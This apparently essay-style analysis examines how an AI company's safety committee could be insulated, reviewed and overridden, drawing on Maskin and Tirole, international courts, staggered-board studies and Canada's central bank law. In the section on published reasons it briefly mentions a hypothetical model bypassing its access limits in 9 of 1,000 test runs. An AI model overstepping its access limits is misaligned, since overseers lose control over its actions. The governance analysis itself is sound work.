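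For routine releases *p* is probably high, because most models don't need a delay. The case for insulation then depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay, and on how good the overseer is. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for an AI company.

After a widely reported accident, the popular choice may be to delay. A panderer would then never release a dangerous model, while an insulated overseer sometimes would. If *p* were 0.6 and a wrong release cost $2.1 billion, the panderer's average loss would be $160 million and the insulated overseer's $284 million. A high cost of wrong releases therefore favors whichever overseer makes fewer of them, which is not always the insulated one.

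### Replacing bad overseers

The simplified version leaves out the main benefit of accountability, the chance to replace bad overseers. In the full model, an official makes one decision, the public keeps the official or draws another at random, and whoever holds the post makes a second decision. If officials care more about the decision than about keeping the job, they follow their own judgment, and the public learns something from their choices. The public then keeps those who made the popular choice and replaces the others.

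When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, this raises the chance that the second decision is right from 80 percent to about 93 percent. When *p* is 0.6, the chance rises only to about 83 percent, because 73 percent of the officials the public replaces were sound but made an unpopular choice. If officials care more about the job than the decision, they all pander in the first round, and the public learns nothing about any of them.

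The outcome also depends on how soon voters learn whether a decision was right. In the model, officials who value the job twice as much as getting their way on one decision will choose correctly, whatever their own preferences, if voters are more likely than not to learn this before the next vote. AI safety decisions seldom produce such evidence, because a delay that prevented harm looks the same as one that was unnecessary.

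In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials also decide whether to spend effort finding out which choice is right. Those who face re-election have less reason to do so, because acting on what they learn may lose them the job. They would rather find out what voters think. Insulation could therefore make an overseer more diligent, but only if the overseer cares about the result.

One conclusion of "The Politician and the Judge" is that accountable officials should make the most important decisions, because they are likely to care more about getting such a decision right than about keeping their jobs. If that is true of an AI overseer weighing the risk of a $50 billion accident, insulation gains little and makes a bad overseer harder to replace. Arthur Burns's record as Federal Reserve chairman is a reason to doubt it. Controlling inflation was the main responsibility of his career, and he still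 loosened monetary policy when Nixon wanted him to.

The model also fits AI companies badly because its voters are the people whose interests count. The people who can punish an AI overseer are mostly managers, investors and colleagues, who lose from a delay but would bear only a small part of the damage from an accident. Maskin and Tirole have a version with a majority and a minority, in which insulating officials works best when the majority's choice is likely enough to harm the minority, or would harm it badly enough. People outside an AI company resemble that minority. Insulating an overseer from investors makes the overseer less accountable to them, but the public loses no accountability if it never had a say over the overseer.

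### Should overseers' votes be public?

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court can have at most two of three things in full: independence, accountability and transparency. They mainly use "accountability" to mean that governments can refuse a judge another term, and "transparency" to mean that outsiders can see how each judge voted. A government that can see a judge's votes and refuse the judge another term can punish the judge for a particular vote, which threatens independence. International courts differ in which of the three they have given up.

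| Court | Judges' terms | Individual votes | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, not renewable | Public | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Some independence |

During the negotiations that created the predecessor of the EU's court in 1951, the Belgian delegate objected that renewable six-year terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers, and asked for nine years instead. The negotiators adopted France's proposal for six years and rejected a Dutch suggestion to let judges publish dissents.

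Dunoff and Pollack claim that judges whose terms are renewable and whose votes are public are at risk of giving way to pressure, not that they always do. The risk disappears if a judge doesn't want another term. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes one critic's counterexamples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to protect judges could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure them, while courts in Costa Rica and Argentina gained some independence despite strong accountability rules.

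Secret votes are a poor choice for an AI company, because managers can probably guess how members voted, and secrecy would mainly hide the votes from the public. A company that wants an independent committee should instead make members' terms non-renewable, and can then publish how each member voted.

Publishing members' advice still exposes them to judgment by future employers. The company could limit this by waiting to publish until six months after the release, when people are less angry. Where members serve renewable terms, as on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the leaders who control renewal can already find out what each member advised. Publication would give outsiders the same information, though it might make leaders angrier about advice that embarrasses them.

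### Do protected boards run companies badly?

The harm from reduced accountability is hard to measure in a safety committee, but researchers have tried to measure it in company boards. If a staggered board's protection makes directors lazy or wasteful, investors should pay less for the company's shares.

Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards had lower values from 1995 to 2002 than otherwise similar companies. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. In a draft of the study, Bebchuk and Cohen (2003) put the median difference at about 6 percent of market value.

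The most useful comparison in NBER's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) is between two kinds of staggered board. Most are set up in the company's charter, which shareholders cannot amend unless the board proposes it. About 10 percent are set up in the bylaws, which shareholders can usually change by themselves. Only the charter kind was associated with significantly lower company value. Both kinds keep a board stable when shareholders are content, so the loss seems to come from directors whom even determined shareholders can't remove. But the bylaw group had so few companies that a real loss there could have gone undetected.

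Struggling companies may also stagger their boards to protect themselves, so low value could be the cause of a staggered board rather than the result. Bebchuk and Cohen tried to rule this out by looking at companies that already had staggered boards in 1990. Those companies were worth less in the later period, even after allowing for their value in 1990.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe reached a different result in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017) by following the same companies over time. In a summary under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), they report that between 1978 and 2015 a company's value tended to rise after it adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. The gains were larger in companies that invested heavily in innovation or depended on a large customer or a partner. One explanation is that partners invest more in a relationship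 when a takeover is less likely to end it.

A change in Massachusetts law offers a better test, because most companies there did not choose to have staggered boards. In 1990 the state made staggered boards the default and made it difficult to opt out. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that the companies' value, research spending and patents then rose, with the effects concentrated in innovating companies. Massachusetts also went through a deep recession and recovery in those years, which may explain some of the change.

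Two Delaware court rulings, a few weeks apart in 2010, first weakened and then restored staggered boards as a defense against takeovers. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, concluded from share prices around the rulings that investors thought staggered boards lowered value. When other researchers challenged the result, Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, reported that it held up in a wide range of further tests.

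In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon questioned both the negative and the positive effects reported in earlier studies, using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. They reproduced Bebchuk and Cohen's negative effect, but it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other features of the companies, such as other takeover defenses. They also reproduced the positive effect, but it disappeared when they split the period in two to allow for changes in the companies over time. They concluded that staggered boards help some companies and hurt others. Cremers, Sepe and Masconale replied in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* that these tests were too weak to find an effect even in artificial data that contained one.

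The average effect of protecting directors is therefore still in dispute, but a large general loss looks unlikely. The more favorable results come from companies somewhat like AI developers, which innovate, need patient investment and rely on a few big partners. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, cited by Cremers and colleagues, also found benefits in recently listed companies. The benefits may not last. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that since the 1990s, companies have become more likely to drop staggered boards as they mature.

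All of these researchers measured value to shareholders. But a protected board might lower the share price by rightly delaying a dangerous model, or raise it by rushing one out. The studies therefore provide evidence about whether secure directors grow lazy or wasteful, but little about whether they make good safety decisions.

### Narrow powers and published reasons

Maskin and Tirole argue that officials whom voters cannot remove should have less discretion than those who face re-election. In their model, an insulated official who is right 80 percent of the time should have discretion only where a fixed rule would be right less often. If officials follow their own judgment despite facing re-election, the public can give them somewhat more discretion, because their choices help voters decide whom to keep.

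The invented committee could be limited to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, with no say over prices, staffing or which models the company builds. Each delay could be capped at eight weeks, and the committee would have to vote again on fresh evidence to extend it. An overcautious committee could still renew a delay repeatedly, but it would have to defend each renewal. Limiting the committee to a list of known dangers would leave the same gap as relying on thresholds alone.

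Limiting an overseer's powers does little to stop it from neglecting its job. Yoshino and Lemos would combine a defined remit with a duty to act, so that an oversight body cannot avoid a hard case by ignoring it. The hypothetical committee could be required to vote on every major release and give reasons for approvals as well as delays.

Published reasons expose some kinds of bad judgment better than others. If the committee writes that the model bypassed its access limits in 9 of every 1,000 runs, another team can repeat the test. Nobody can directly check an estimate that the chance of a $50 billion accident is 2 percent, but outsiders can ask how the committee reached it and whether it used the same method for the last model. An overseer who wants a job at the company can still write a plausible approval. Published reasons can also reveal how to exploit a fault, so the company might publish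 a summary at once and the details after engineers have fixed the fault.

### Reviewing the overseer's work

An outside review can provide some of the evidence that ordinary events don't. Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluation boards, such as the office that audits the US government for Congress, help voters judge officials sooner. They also offer a tentative reason to insulate the evaluators, who might themselves pander if they had to please the same voters.

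Every two years, reviewers could examine ten of the invented committee's past decisions, chosen at random and including approvals. They would see only what the committee knew at the time, repeat some of the tests, and record their own decisions before learning the committee's. If they looked only at delays, they would catch an overcautious committee but miss a captured or idle one.

Ten decisions are too few to judge an overseer reliably. Even if reviewers could tell for certain which decisions were right, an overseer who is right 60 percent of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. One who is right 80 percent of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer. Reviewers will also make mistakes, so a poor score should lead to a closer look rather than automatic dismissal.

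Maskin and Tirole point out that better measurement helps only if the official is accountable for the results. The draft clause would prevent that accountability, because poor judgment is not among its grounds for removal. The company could add a ground for consistently poor judgment, provided that the reviewers find it across at least ten decisions and a panel with no stake in any of those decisions agrees. The panel's members would hold no shares in the company or its competitors and have no contracts with them. They might include a retired judge and a former accident investigator, and four of the five would have to vote for removal.

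Review by a panel would let the company replace a chair who had been wrong for years, but managers could lobby the panel, or complain about the chair until the reviewers expected to find fault. The panel would need protection too, and somebody would have to appoint it. Managers would have less reason to press it in any one week, though, because it would meet rarely and never decide on a release.

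Limited terms remove bad overseers without anyone having to make a finding against them. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials who don't share the public's aims get every decision wrong. If *q*, the chance that an official shares those aims, is 0.8, one official who makes two decisions has a 20 percent chance of getting both wrong. If a new official makes the second decision, the chance that both are wrong falls to 4 percent, though the average number of right decisions stays the same. Maskin and Tirole don't favor replacing officials as often as possible, because new ones need time to learn the job.

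### How Canada came to have a public override

James Coyne became governor of Canada's central bank in 1955, with a seven-year term that the government could not end over a disagreement. By 1960 unemployment was around 7 percent, yet Coyne kept monetary policy tight and gave speeches warning that Canadians were living beyond their means. More than two dozen academic economists signed a letter calling for a new governor. Many economists have since agreed that the policy was too tight, so Coyne may be an example of a protected official who was wrong.

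Ministers had told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, not theirs. The law gave them no clear way to overrule Coyne, the bank's governor, so they attacked him personally. In May 1961 the finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked Coyne to resign and complained publicly about a pension increase that the bank's directors had approved. Coyne refused. The government then introduced a bill that declared the post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, gave Coyne a hearing and rejected the bill. Coyne resigned the same day, less than six months before his term was due to end.

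The next governor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the bank would run monetary policy from day to day, but the government could direct it if the two seriously disagreed. Parliament put this into law in 1967. The finance minister may give the bank a written directive after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period, and the government must publish it. The bank has to obey, though people generally expect a governor who disagreed to resign.

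Britain gave its central bank control of interest rates in 1998 and kept a narrower power for the Treasury.

| Rule | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| When ministers may use it | After a disagreement with the governor over policy | In extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it |
| Publication | Official gazette, then Parliament | An order put before Parliament |
| Parliament's approval | Not needed | Both Houses, within 28 days |
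| Duration | The period stated in the directive | At most three months |

Canada's rule is better for correcting a governor who is merely mistaken because it is easier to use, whereas Britain's lets the Treasury intervene only in a crisis. No Canadian government issued a directive in the first 50 years, and the British Treasury did not use its power even in the 2008 financial crisis.

That record could mean that the prospect of publicity deters ministers from interfering. It could also mean that central banks avoid decisions that would provoke a directive, or that ministers get what they want in private. The Coyne affair is better evidence of what happens when a government has no override and must remove the governor to change policy. Nobody had formal power to override OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but the company's employees effectively did so by threatening to leave.

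### Overriding a delayed release

The invented company's board can already set aside the committee's decision in writing and with reasons. To make that a public override, the company could add these rules:

- The directors hear the committee first, and each director's vote goes on record.
- The directive names the model, the committee's finding and the board's reasons for rejecting it.
- The company publishes the directive and the committee's reply at least seven days before the release.
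- The directive covers one release, and lapses if tests find a new fault.
- The committee's members keep their posts.

If the chair has misread the tests and the true risk is 0.02 percent, the company's engineers can probably show the directors the mistake. The board then issues a directive at the end of the third week and releases the model a week later. At $50 million in lost sales a week, that saves $200 million, and the company doesn't have to accuse the chair of anything.

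If the risk really is 2 percent, the directors can save the same $200 million only by publicly accepting $1 billion in expected damage. Customers, insurers and regulators would read the directive before the release, and lawyers would quote it after an accident. Chief Justice Roberts wanted voters to know whom to blame for what an agency does. With a signed directive, the public would know whom to blame for a release without anyone having the power to dismiss the committee.

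Publicity deters directors only if the readers object. Investors may welcome an early release. If a confident board claims that the committee has exaggerated the risk, outsiders may be unable to judge whether it has. The company could have an outside evaluator repeat the disputed test during the seven days and publish the result alongside the directive. Details that would help an attacker could go to the regulator alone.

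A model release is also harder to reverse than an interest rate decision. Canada's government can withdraw a bad directive, and the bank can change the rate at its next meeting. The invented company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but the model may already have done harm, and the company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The board might need to wait 30 days or get a regulator's consent before the release of a downloadable model.

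The override should be this demanding only when the directors want to release a model that the committee has blocked. If the committee approves a model that the directors think is dangerous, the directors should be able to delay it by an ordinary vote, without publishing anything. The company could then respond quickly if the committee is idle or captured. But the directors might not use this power if they want the release as much as the managers do.
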